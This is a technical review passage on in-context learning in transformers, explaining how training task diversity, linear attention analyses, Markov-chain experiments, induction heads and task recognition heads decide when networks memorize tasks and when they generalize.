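*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity by the directions in which task vectors can point. Suppose each task vector has ten coefficients. One family of tasks uses only coefficients 1 to 6 and sets the rest to zero, and another uses only 5 to 10. Each family occupies a six-dimensional subspace, and the two share two dimensions. Diversity is the number of dimensions that the families do not share. Each family contains unlimited tasks, so this measure does not depend on M.

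Kwon and colleagues use this definition to explain how diversity affects the speed of training. In-context learning often begins with a long plateau in the training loss. In Kirsch and colleagues' image experiments, this plateau grew longer with more tasks. Mixing different kinds of tasks can shorten it. In one of Kwon and colleagues' experiments, a transformer left the plateau sooner when it trained on three kinds of regression together than on any of them alone.

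For two families of equal size, they calculated how long a simplified transformer takes to leave the plateau. They compared this with training on a single family that uses all the same directions equally. If s is the fraction of each family's dimensions that both share, the ratio of the two times is approximately

(1 + s) / (1 + √s)

In the example above, s is 2/6, and the mixture reduces the time by about 15%, out of a possible maximum of about 17%. It saves no time if the families share none of their dimensions or all of them. The shared directions occur in both families, so they have twice the average strength of the others and the network learns them first. Learning them raises a weight that scales the response in every direction, so the network then learns the remaining directions quickly.

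The calculation assumes very long contexts and very small initial weights, and it relies on an approximate relation between the shared and unshared directions. The effect attributed to diversity comes from unequal variance across directions. In this model, training depends only on how much the task vectors vary in each direction, so a single family with twice the variance in the shared directions would train just as fast.

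Their other result concerns tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution. Suppose one family of training tasks uses coefficients 1 to 5 and the other uses 6 to 10. A task that uses all ten never occurs in training, but the simplified network can solve it because it has learned to use all ten directions. In general, it can solve any task that is a combination of training directions. On tasks that also use other directions, its error grows with the angle between the new task's subspace and the training subspaces.

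Kwon and colleagues present this as an explanation of generalization beyond the training distribution, including the results of Goddard and colleagues, but it cannot explain the transition at 120°. Even a very narrow cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, so every task on the sphere is a linear combination of vectors from the cap. By this criterion, training on any of the caps should have been enough. Transformers trained on narrow caps still failed on tasks outside them, so covering all the directions is not enough for a full transformer, though it may be necessary.

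### An exact calculation for linear attention

The simplified transformer in this calculation is a single layer of linear attention, which Lu and colleagues also used to derive how the error depends on M. To predict the target for a new input x, it computes

ŷ = x · Γ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)

where Γ is a matrix of learned weights. If the inputs have independent coefficients with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the task vector w as the number of examples grows. With few examples it is a noisy estimate, and Γ can correct it by shrinking it or by favoring some directions. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, describe the same computation as one step of gradient descent on the examples, with Γ as the step size.

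Lu and colleagues analyze a version that also uses the average of yᵢ². Because the prediction is linear in the weights, training is a ridge regression for Γ with an explicit solution. They calculated the solution's error in the limit where the number of coefficients, d, becomes very large and three ratios stay fixed: the number of context examples per coefficient, the number of tasks per coefficient (M/d), and the number of training sequences divided by d². Determining d coefficients takes about d examples in a context, and determining the roughly d² weights in Γ takes about d² training sequences. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with about 100 coefficients agree closely with it.

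To measure how well the model generalizes, Lu and colleagues subtract its error on the training tasks from its error on new tasks. For ridge regression this gap is zero. For linear attention with no noise, very long contexts and a very large number of training sequences, the gap is

1 − M/d if M is less than d, and 0 if M is greater than d

on the scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With noise, the part below d is larger by a constant factor, but the transition remains at M = d.

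Six random task vectors with eight coefficients span six of the eight dimensions, and a network trained on them learns to use only those six. On average, a new task has a quarter of its squared length in the two dimensions the network does not use, which matches the formula's 1 − 6/8. Eight or more random tasks span all eight dimensions, the same condition that Kwon and colleagues found for their subspaces.

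The transition is less abrupt with shorter contexts and less data. Well above M = d, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to d/M. dMMSE's gap closes far more slowly because the number of stored tasks it needs grows exponentially with d.

More training sequences do not always help linear attention. With very little regularization, its error rises to a sharp peak when the number of sequences is about d², the number of weights, and then falls. Lu and colleagues also found a peak in full transformers, at a number of sequences roughly proportional to d². They trained these transformers with many passes over a fixed set of sequences, so the peak need not occur in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where no sequence repeated.

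Wu and colleagues asked how many tasks linear attention needs when each task supplies one training sequence. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors and an initial error that fades quickly, the excess error is at most proportional to an effective dimension divided by the number of tasks. The effective dimension is at most d², which it reaches when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The number of tasks needed then grows as d² rather than d. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues, because with one sequence per task the number of tasks is also the number of sequences.

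How the inputs vary affects how many tasks are enough, because the effective dimension can be much smaller when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. If each input coefficient has half the variance of the one before, the bound no longer depends on d. When Wu and colleagues simulated this case, raising the number of coefficients from 10 to 100 hardly changed performance. The bound gives no information about memorization, since no task ever recurs.

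### Nonlinear tasks

The threshold M = d leaves open which dimension matters when a network transforms its inputs. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) studied tasks in which y is a fixed curve applied to a single number, a·x, where x is the input and the direction a defines the task. In their main example, the curve is a straight line with some added curvature.

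One experiment compared two networks with 32 inputs. The kernel learner expands the inputs into 559 fixed features, which cover all linear and quadratic terms, and then applies linear attention to these features. The feature learner applies linear attention to the 32 inputs and then passes the result through a learned curve. Both networks trained on 24 tasks, with 1,024 examples in each context.

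| Network | Training sequences | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Kernel learner | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Feature learner | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With enough data, the kernel learner outperformed the feature learner on the training tasks but remained much worse on new ones. The 24 tasks amount to 0.75 per dimension for the feature learner but only 0.04 for the kernel learner, so a training set that is fairly diverse for the first network is hardly diverse at all for the second.

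More sequences from the same 24 tasks would not close this gap. Gu and colleagues calculated that with unlimited sequences, the error on new tasks would be about 0.36 for the feature learner and 0.67 for the kernel learner. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely match their simulations. With more tasks, the kernel learner also loses its advantage on the training tasks.

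### One task per coefficient or thousands?

Linear attention needs about one task per coefficient, while the standard transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on eight-coefficient tasks needed between 2,048 and 4,096 per coefficient.

An obvious explanation is that linear attention cannot carry out the dMMSE calculation. In the earlier example with training tasks +1 and −1, the dMMSE estimate rose only from 0.96 to 1.00 when y rose from 0.5 to 1. With linear attention, the estimate would double, because it is proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢ. The extra yᵢ² term does not help, because it is the same for positive and negative y. The model can learn which directions the training tasks use but cannot pick out one stored task, so it has little left to memorize once the tasks cover all directions.

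Training linear attention finds the lowest loss the model can reach, and with many tasks this solution is itself a general method. A full transformer, by contrast, still follows ridge regression above the threshold, even though a memorizing solution with a lower training loss is available, at least in principle.

The components that linear attention lacks do not alone produce a late transition. Lu and colleagues trained a transformer with ordinary attention and MLPs on problems with 20, 40 and 80 coefficients, and the gap between its performance on new and training tasks approached zero at slightly fewer tasks than coefficients. The standard transformer of Raventós and colleagues also has these components, but it still followed dMMSE with 64 tasks and eight coefficients, which is eight tasks per coefficient.

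The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. With 20 tasks and 20 coefficients, Lu and colleagues had only 200 distinct training sequences per task, while Raventós and colleagues had about two million per task when M was 64. Below the threshold, more data moves a network toward dMMSE, so a network with little data per task has less opportunity to memorize. Lu and colleagues also used a much smaller network, with two blocks and vectors only slightly longer than the inputs, and it may have been too small to compute dMMSE. If so, the original explanation could still hold for it.

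Most of the remaining difference comes from how the threshold is defined. The threshold of more than 16,000 tasks is based on the effect of additional data, not on the error on new tasks. Other large transformers needed fewer tasks when judged by their error on new ones. The ten-layer network of Goddard and colleagues solved new tasks across the whole sphere after training on 2,048 tasks with ten coefficients, though its training data had no noise and 50 examples per sequence.

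Linear attention thus has no late threshold because it cannot represent dMMSE, but this does not explain the whole difference in numbers. A direct test would be to train the transformer of Lu and colleagues, and a larger network, on thousands of times more sequences with the same tasks. If the original transformer lacked only the data to memorize, its transition should move to a larger number of tasks. If it was too small to carry out dMMSE, only the larger network's transition should move.

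## What computation does each kind of trained transformer carry out?

A transformer that has memorized its tasks condenses the context into a summary of which task is present, which its later layers use to look up a stored answer. A transformer that has learned the general method usually finds the earlier points in the context that match the current one and averages what came next. The regression experiments show only which predictor a network's answers resemble, and different computations can give the same answers. Researchers understand these computations best for Markov chains, where two layers are enough for both solutions.

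### Sequences from one of M chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, so a table of these probabilities for a chain with ten states has ten rows, one for each current state. In the long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares are its stationary distribution.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew M random tables, with M between 4 and 2,048, and used the same tables throughout training. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M chains and generated 512 states from it. A two-layer transformer had to predict each state from the states before it. As in the regression experiments, almost every sequence was new, even though the tasks repeated.

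### Four ways to predict the next state

Park and colleagues distinguish four algorithms for predicting the next state. A network can either retrieve a stored chain or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone, and in both cases it can count either single states or pairs of neighboring states.

Suppose the current state is s, and let n(t) be the number of times state t has occurred among the n states so far. Let n(s→t) be the number of times t has directly followed s, and n(s→) the number of times any state has followed s. The two inference algorithms then give these probabilities that the next state is t:

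single-state inference: (n(t) + 1) / (n + 10)

pair inference: (n(s→t) + 1) / (n(s→) + 10)

These apply the counting method from the urn example to ten states instead of two colors. Park and colleagues leave out the added 1 and 10 in the single-state formula, which makes little difference in a long sequence.

The two retrieval algorithms average the M stored tables:

p₁T₁(s→t) + p₂T₂(s→t) + … + p_M T_M(s→t)

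Here Tᵢ(s→t) is the probability that chain i moves from s to t, and pᵢ is the posterior probability of chain i. Single-state retrieval calculates pᵢ by multiplying the stationary probabilities of all the states in the sequence, ignoring their order. Pair retrieval multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions. Pair retrieval is the memorizing predictor for this problem, and pair inference is the generalizing one.

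A smaller example has two states, A and B, and two stored chains. The first chain switches to the other state with probability 0.8 at every step, so it spends half its time in each. The second moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.4, so it spends two thirds of its time in A. The sequence so far is

A B A B A B A A B A

The sequence contains six As and four Bs. A is followed by B four times and by A once, while B is always followed by A. The state counts slightly favor the second chain, with odds of 1.1 to 1, but the pairs of consecutive states favor the first chain by 768 to 1. The last column of the table gives the predictions for the same ten states reordered as A A B B A A A B B A.

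| Algorithm | Probability that B comes next | Same states, reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Pair inference | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Single-state retrieval | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Pair retrieval | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If the first chain produced the original sequence, the correct probability is 0.80, which pair retrieval reaches after ten observed states and pair inference reaches only with a longer sequence. The difference is much larger when the chains have ten possible states. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 stored chains, pair retrieval comes close to its best performance after about 100 observed states, while pair inference needs about 10,000 to do comparably well. Pair retrieval needs fewer because picking one chain out of 128 takes far less information than estimating a whole table of probabilities.

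Retrieval can get worse with a longer sequence when the sequence comes from a chain that is not stored. The posterior concentrates on the closest stored chain, and with ten states that chain usually predicts the new one less accurately than a plain average of all the stored chains.

### Which algorithm does a trained network follow?

To test which statistics a network uses, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in a sequence and measured how much less accurate the network's predictions became. Shuffling should have little effect on a network that uses only single-state counts, but it should make one that uses pairs much less accurate.

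A second test checks for stored chains. Park and colleagues gave the network sequences from a new chain and worked out the full table of probabilities implied by its predictions. They then measured the table's distance to the nearest of the M training chains and to the nearest of M other random chains. The table should be about equally close to both if the network infers everything from the context, but closer to a training chain if the network retrieves stored chains.

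Together, the two tests divide the combinations of M and training time into four regions. In each region, one of the four algorithms also closely matches the network's predictions. The table shows the order in which networks passed through these regions during training runs of about 108,000 steps.

| Training chains (M) | Algorithms in order of appearance |
|---|---|
| 4 | Single-state inference, single-state retrieval, pair retrieval |
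| 64 | Single-state inference, pair inference, pair retrieval |
| 2,048 | Single-state inference, pair inference |

Gibson and colleagues found the same four regions in a similar network. Pair inference appeared only above about 94 chains, and they extrapolated that it would last indefinitely only above about 7,000.

Near the boundaries, the networks mix algorithms. Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions with a weighted average of the four algorithms and got a nearly perfect match, with slightly larger errors at the boundaries. Any four sufficiently flexible predictors could fit this well, so they added four arbitrary ones, such as one that always predicts the same state. These received almost no weight. Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how well the network would do on new chains.

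Park and colleagues gave their networks the pattern 0, 1, 2 repeated many times, a sequence that a random chain is unlikely to produce. A network in the single-state inference region gave nearly the same probabilities whatever the last state was. A network in the pair inference region continued the pattern without errors. After further training moved it to pair retrieval, it switched to the transitions of a similar training chain, and its accuracy fell to about a third.

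### The induction head

To carry out pair inference, a transformer has to find every earlier occurrence of the current state and count what followed. A single attention layer cannot easily do this because the vector at each position at first represents only that position's own state, so the vector right after an earlier A contains no information about that A. Two layers do this together in a circuit called an induction head.

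In the first layer, every position attends to the position before it and copies that state into an unused part of its own vector. Each position then holds both its own state and the previous one. In the second layer, the last position compares its own state with the stored previous state at every position. It attends to the positions where the two match and averages their states.

For the example sequence, which ends in A, the two layers produce the following.

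| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Previous state, copied by layer 1 | – | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | B |
| Match with the current A in layer 2 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Five positions match, and four of them hold a B, so the average gives the raw pair frequencies, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. The best prediction for B is 0.71 because it includes the added counts, whose effect shrinks as the sequence grows. A final MLP can turn the frequencies into the log-probabilities that the network has to output.

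In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can carry out this computation. They also trained small transformers on a new random chain for every sequence, mostly with two or three states, so there was nothing to memorize. The trained transformers came close to the best possible predictions, and their attention followed the two steps above. Earlier work on language models had described induction heads as circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Edelman and colleagues call their version a statistical induction head because it averages over all earlier occurrences, which gives probabilities.

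The second layer's matching can vary in strength. Gibson and colleagues describe this strength with a single number, β, which multiplies the weight of every matching position by e^β. At β = 0, the second layer averages all ten positions equally and gives 0.4 for B, the share of Bs in the sequence. At β = 3, a matching position counts about 20 times as much as a non-matching one, and the result is 0.76. As β grows further, the result approaches 0.8. In this circuit, single-state inference (β = 0) and pair inference (large β) are therefore two ends of a continuous range.

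Attention patterns in Park and colleagues' networks fit this account. They trained a network with one head per layer on 64 chains and examined its attention at three points in training. After 189 steps, when the network followed single-state inference, both layers spread their attention widely over the sequence. After 855 steps, when it followed pair inference, the first layer attended almost only to the previous state, and the second layer's attention peaked exactly at the positions after earlier occurrences of the current state. By step 110,133, the network had moved to pair retrieval. The first layer still attended to the previous state, but now also partly to the current one, and the second layer's attention was again almost uniform.

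The same contrast appears between networks trained on different numbers of chains. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained networks on between 1 and 10,000 chains, each with 30 states. The networks that memorized the training chains attended uniformly to the whole context, while those that generalized had the attention pattern of an induction head. Very small networks trained on many chains did neither.

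Lepage and colleagues also got networks to generalize from a single chain by randomly renaming its states in every sequence. These networks did about as well on new chains as networks that received a new chain every time. Thirty states can be renamed in about 10³² ways, each producing a different table, so this one chain was in effect an enormous number of tasks.

### Which connections matter?

Attention patterns show which positions a head reads from, but not what the rest of the network does with that information, so Gibson and colleagues traced the connections between the parts of their network. In a transformer, each attention layer and MLP adds its output to a running total that every later part reads from, so a diagram can represent the network as parts and the connections between them. The diagram of their network has 23 connections, counting the operations inside the attention layers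 as separate parts.

Gibson and colleagues ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector that passed along each connection. Then they ran it again, replacing the vector on one connection with its average over all the sequences. The average keeps a typical value but removes anything specific to a particular sequence. If the predictions hardly change, the network did not need what that connection transmits. They kept the connections whose replacement changed the predictions most, and disabled all the others at once to check whether the remaining circuit still worked. They also added and removed single connections and corrected the circuits accordingly.

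The resulting circuits retained much of the full network's performance. In the very short circuit for single-state inference, the first attention layer averages all the states in the sequence, and the first MLP turns this average into a prediction without using the current state. The circuit for single-state retrieval combines the same average with the current state, and both MLPs help produce the probabilities of the stored chain.

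For pair inference, the trace confirmed that the transformer uses an induction head, with one difference from the textbook version. The second attention layer read mostly from the output of the first MLP instead of directly from the states and the first attention layer. An induction head does not need this extra step, but the computation is essentially the same.

### The task recognition head

The circuit for pair retrieval also begins with attention to the previous state but works differently after that. Gibson and colleagues call it a task recognition head, and it has three steps.

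1. The first MLP turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, which they write as λ(previous state, current state).
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is the task vector, φ.
3. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and produces the probabilities of the next state.

In an induction head, the current state determines which positions the second layer attends to. The second layer of a task recognition head instead attends to all positions about equally, and the model uses the current state only at the last step.

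The formula for pair retrieval suggests why averaging is useful here. The probability of a sequence under a stored chain is a product over its pairs, so its logarithm is a sum over them. In the example with two chains, each A→B contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of the first chain, each A→A contributes −1.39, each B→A 0.69, and each B→B −1.10. The average over the nine pairs is 0.77 for the original sequence, which favors the first chain, and −0.24 for the reordered sequence, which favors the second. A single average is therefore enough to tell these two chains apart. More chains require more averages, and a trained network does not have to use these particular ones.

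The first MLP is essential because attention alone can only add separate contributions from the previous and current states, and averaging these sums loses the information about which states occurred together. In both versions of the example sequence, A comes first in five of the nine pairs and second in five, so these averages are identical, even though A→B occurs four times in the original and only twice in the reordered version. To preserve this difference, the MLP must apply a nonlinear step that depends on the combination of the two states before the averaging.

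The reduced circuit works well for networks trained on 32 chains. For networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues had to restore many more connections to recover performance. The three-step description therefore leaves out some interactions in these networks, though the task vector still has the same role.

### What the task vector does and contains

The strongest evidence for that role comes from swapping task vectors between sequences. Gibson and colleagues ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from one chain and saved the output of the second attention layer at every position. They then substituted these vectors while running the network on a sequence from another chain. The network now predicted from the first chain's table, using the row for the second sequence's current state. For example, if the saved vectors came from the chain that switches with probability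 0.8 and the second sequence had just reached B, such a network would predict A with probability 0.8.

The second MLP therefore gets the chain's identity from the task vector and the current state from elsewhere. The swap also worked for single-state retrieval, where the task vector comes from the first attention layer.

Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the task vector contains about which chain is present. Identifying one of M equally likely chains takes log₂ M bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. During training, the estimate rose toward this maximum, and the task vectors of different chains formed increasingly separate clusters. The swap proves that the network uses this information, which the estimate and the clusters alone would not. The estimate assumes that the second layer averages evenly and that the task vectors of each chain follow a bell curve. For 64 chains,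 the estimate fell late in training, which they attribute to their method.

A swap could succeed whether the task vector represents how likely each stored chain is or holds a compressed table of the pair frequencies in the sequence, from which the second MLP then works out the chain. To distinguish these possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained simple linear readouts to recover either the chain's identity or the pair frequencies from the task vectors. Because vectors optimized to encode one of these quantities also contain information about the other, the researchers used such vectors as the benchmark for the other quantity. When M was small enough for the size of the network, the task vectors beat the benchmark for the chain's identity, but they never beat it for the pair frequencies. The task vectors of memorizing networks thus mainly represent which stored chain is likely to be present.

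The stored tables must be in the weights that turn the task vector into a prediction. Park and colleagues looked for them in the 256 neurons of the second MLP. Each neuron pushes the prediction toward a particular set of next-state probabilities. For each table row they tried to reconstruct, they chose the neuron whose probabilities were closest to the row's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical.

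| Network | Average divergence, training chains | Average divergence, new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 chains | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Trained on 64 chains | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Trained on 2,048 chains | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With four chains, the neurons match the training chains clearly better than new ones. With 64, the difference is small, even though this network also ends up retrieving stored chains. Four chains have only 40 rows, but 64 chains have 640, which is too many for 256 neurons to represent separately. Park and colleagues had to combine more neurons to reproduce a row as M grew, which makes stored tables harder to find in single neurons.

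Changing the size of the MLPs gives more direct evidence that they are important for storage. When Park and colleagues made the MLPs' hidden layers 16 times smaller, retrieval became much weaker, and pair inference appeared with only 32 training chains. When they made the hidden layers four times larger than usual, a network trained on 64 chains never went through pair inference.

### The same circuit can also generalize

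A task recognition head does not have to memorize chains. The task vector could hold the frequencies of all the pairs in the sequence instead of identifying a stored chain. The second MLP would then read out the row for the current state. In the original example sequence, A→B makes up 4/9 of the pairs and A→A makes up 1/9. If the current state is A, dividing 4/9 by the sum of these two frequencies gives B a probability of 0.8. This calculation would match the result of an induction head for any chain.

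Ten states form 100 possible pairs, so the task vector needs about 100 numbers to represent all their frequencies. An induction head selects the matching positions before it averages, so it only has to represent the frequencies of the ten states that can follow the current one. The standard network used by Gibson and colleagues has 64 numbers per position, which is enough for an induction head but not for the frequencies of all 100 pairs.

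One experiment used a reduced model without attention to test whether a task recognition head can generalize. The model receives pairs of neighboring states directly, encodes each pair with one MLP, averages the encodings and decodes the average with another MLP. It cannot form an induction head, but with a task vector of about 100 or more numbers and a very large number of training chains, it performed nearly as well as pair inference on both training chains and new ones.

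Gibson and colleagues also tested a full transformer, forcing its second attention layer to attend equally to all positions, which rules out an induction head. All four algorithms, including pair inference, appeared again once the vectors at each position had about 100 numbers.

Uniform attention in the second layer therefore does not prove memorization, although it accompanied memorization in the unrestricted networks of all three groups that varied the number of chains. To establish memorization, one also has to test the network on new chains. A network with enough capacity for the general method may still not learn it. When Gibson and colleagues trained the reduced model on few chains, it memorized them even if its task vector was large enough for all 100 pair frequencies.

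## Why does the switch from memorizing to in-context learning occur where it does?

The switch depends on how fast a transformer can store its tasks and, at much larger numbers of tasks, on how many it can store. With few training tasks, the network stores them all before it develops a general method for learning in context. With more tasks, storing them takes longer, so the general method develops first. With far more, the network apparently cannot store them well enough to benefit, so it keeps the general method. For Markov chains with ten states, the first change comes at about 94 chains and the second at an estimated 7,000.

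### Not enough room, or not enough time

The simplest explanation is limited capacity, meaning that a network's limited number of weights can store only so many tasks. As long as all M tasks fit, memorizing them gives the lowest training loss. Once they no longer fit, an incomplete memory predicts worse than the general method, so the network learns the general method instead.

The alternative explanation is that one part of the network gradually stores the tasks while another develops the general method, and whichever predicts well first removes most of the error that would have trained the other. More tasks take longer to store, which gives the general method more time to develop.

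If capacity sets the threshold, the threshold should rise with network size and should not depend on how fast each part of the network learns. If a race between the parts sets it, speeding up or slowing down one part should move the threshold, even in a network of the same size.

### Recalling a label or copying it

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) compares the two explanations on a simplified version of Chan and colleagues' image task. The training set contains M items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed, randomly chosen label of +1 or −1. Each sequence contains 100 labeled items from this set, followed by a repeat of one of them without its label, and the network has to predict the missing label. As in the image task, the network can recall the label from training or copy it from the context.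 Separate tests with new items and with training items that don't appear in the context show which it does.

The transformer has a single attention layer followed by an MLP. An induction head needs two attention layers, but one is enough here because each item shares a vector with its label, so the network only has to find the matching item.

Networks trained on far fewer than about 10,000 pairs recalled the labels and failed on new items, while those trained on far more copied labels instead of recalling them. Copying developed abruptly, with accuracy on new items staying at chance for a long time and then jumping to nearly 100%.

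### The minimal model

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that keeps recall and copying separate. The MLP receives only the unlabeled item, so it can only recall. The attention head can only copy. Each produces a score, positive for the label +1 and negative for −1, and the model adds the two scores:

probability of +1 = σ(z_MLP + z_att), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z_att = w × (average of the labels in the context, weighted by attention)

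Two adjustable numbers describe the whole attention head. The first, β, controls attention to the matching item, which gets e^β times as much as any other item. With 100 items in the context, the match gets 1% of the attention at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. The second, w, sets how much the resulting average contributes to the prediction. Copying works when both numbers are large, but both start near zero.

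This model is a guess about which features of the transformer matter. Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive it from the transformer, so its value depends on whether its predictions hold for the real network.

### How memorizing slows copying

With the usual logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient on either score equals the probability the model gives the wrong label. This is 0.5 at the start, when the model is guessing, and falls to 0.01 once the MLP gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The attention head then learns 50 times more slowly than at the start, even though it has not learned anything yet.

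Let c be the probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training set, and let N be the number of labeled items in the context. Near the start of training, w and β change at the rates

dw/dt = (c/N) × (e^β − a·w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) × w·e^β

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the MLP. The factor 1/N appears because the matching item at first gets only about 1/N of the attention. For the same reason, the attention head has almost no effect on the MLP at this stage. The MLP memorizes at its own pace, and as it does so, c falls and the attention head slows down.

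These equations also explain the sudden jump in accuracy. First w becomes positive, and then β begins to grow. As β increases, the factor e^β makes both w and β grow faster, so their growth is barely visible for a long time and then becomes very fast.

### How long each side takes

While w is small, the term a·w hardly matters. Without it, dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dβ = 1/w, so w = √(2(β − β₀)) if w starts at zero and β at β₀. Putting this into the second equation leaves an equation for β alone. Integrating it up to the explosion gives the time t at which copying emerges:

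2 ∫ c dt (from 0 to t) = √(2π) × N × e^(−β₀)

The left side is the error signal the attention head has received by time t, and the right side is the total it needs.

With an unlimited supply of new pairs, the MLP cannot memorize anything, c stays at 1/2, and the left side is t. Copying then takes about 2.5 × N × e^(−β₀) units of time, which differ from training steps by a constant factor. This time is proportional to the context length N and depends strongly on the starting value β₀. A network that starts at β₀ = −0.5 takes 2.7 times as long as one that starts at 0.5.

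With a finite number of pairs, c falls as the MLP memorizes them, and the left side may level off. The left side's final value, T, measures how long the MLP takes to memorize the training set. The network learns to copy only if T exceeds the amount the attention head needs.

Both explanations are special cases of this condition. If the MLP cannot store all the pairs, c never falls to zero, T is infinite, and the network always learns to copy eventually. The smallest M for which this happens would be a capacity threshold. If the MLP can store them all, T is finite and the outcome depends on the race between memorizing and learning to copy. An uneven distribution of pairs can also make T infinite, because the MLP may never memorize the rare ones. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' experiments, in which some networks recalled only the most common characters and relied on the context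 for the rest.

To find out which case applied, Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP alone on sets of 500 to 50,000 pairs. T was finite throughout, and the MLP memorized sets of up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly, so it still had spare capacity at the threshold. T grew roughly as M^0.7, so memorizing ten times as many pairs takes about five times as long. They measured this exponent and know of no theory that predicts it.

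At the threshold, T equals the amount the attention head needs. M^0.7 is then proportional to N × e^(−β₀), and since 1/0.7 is about 1.43,

threshold M ∝ N^1.43 × e^(−1.43 β₀)

### Testing the predictions on the transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then measured the original transformer's threshold at several context lengths N. The threshold grew as N^1.41, very close to the predicted N^1.43, so doubling the context length raises it by a factor of about 2.7. This is a demanding test because the predicted exponent comes from MLPs trained without any context. The result is also evidence against a pure capacity limit, since a longer context does not give the MLP more pairs to store.

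They also measured how long copying takes to develop when every training step uses new pairs. The median time over about 100 seeds grew in proportion to N, as predicted. Some seeds took much longer than the rest, as expected if the time depends exponentially on the initial weights. A two-layer transformer showed the same pattern.

Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 pairs for up to 450,000 steps, and most learned to copy either early or not at all. Kirsch and colleagues found a similar split in image classifiers, which either memorized or generalized.

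The minimal model explains why so few networks learn late. The error signal is strong at first and then fades. Suppose half of the remaining signal arrives every 10,000 steps. An attention head that requires 50% of the total then starts copying after 10,000 steps, and one that requires 75% starts after 20,000. One that requires 99% takes about 66,000 steps, and one that requires 101% never starts copying. Different seeds give different starting values, so the required amount varies, but only a narrow range of amounts leads to late copying.

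### Contexts with exactly balanced labels

The model also predicts that a seemingly minor change to the data can prevent in-context learning. In an ordinary sequence the labels are random, so 100 items might include 55 with the label +1. The last item repeats one of the 100 at random, so its label is +1 with probability 0.55. The network can use this hint without matching any items, by averaging all the labels and giving the average a positive weight w. Once w is positive, β starts to grow, so using the hint leads the network to copying, even though the hint itself has little to do with copying.

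If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, the hint disappears. The first growth equation becomes dw/dt = (c/N) × (e^β − 1), so from a starting point near zero, each of the two numbers grows only if the other is positive. If both start slightly negative, they become more negative. The attention head then avoids the matching item and reverses the average label of the others. This average is a far weaker clue than the copied label, but it carries some information because 49 of the other 99 labels agree with the missing one and 50 disagree.

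Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 transformers on balanced sequences for each number of pairs. Far fewer learned to copy, and the threshold was much higher. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the usual threshold, many never learned to copy, and some got stuck at an intermediate accuracy. Capacity cannot explain the difference, because these networks were the same size as before and had the same kind of pairs to store.

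Another test checks the assumption that the scores for recall and copying add up. A network that has learned to copy makes confident mistakes when the context contains no match, because it copies the label of some other item. If the scores add up, the loss on such sequences should be about −½ times the natural logarithm of the loss on new pairs. For example, a loss of 0.01 on new pairs would correspond to a loss of 2.3 on sequences without a match. The transformers' losses followed this relation closely in runs where in-context learning later faded, as it also does in the minimal model.

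The theory predicts how the threshold changes with context length, but not its value of about 10,000. It also treats different items as completely dissimilar, which is only roughly true of 63-dimensional vectors and becomes a problem in very long contexts. Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that capacity sets the threshold in other networks.

### About 94 Markov chains: a race

Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in the two-layer transformer they trained on Markov chains. After an early phase of single-state inference, the network either begins to retrieve stored chains or forms an induction head. Storing more chains takes longer, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are.

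To locate the switch, they measured how much of the second layer's attention went to states that directly follow an earlier occurrence of the current state. They counted the induction head as formed if this share exceeded 0.45 at any time during 10,000 training steps. The smallest number of chains for which it formed was about 94. Park and colleagues had compared similar networks after 839 steps and found that the error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 chains.

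The outcome near this threshold again depended on the seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains. In some networks the induction head formed early, and in the others it had not formed after 50,000 steps.

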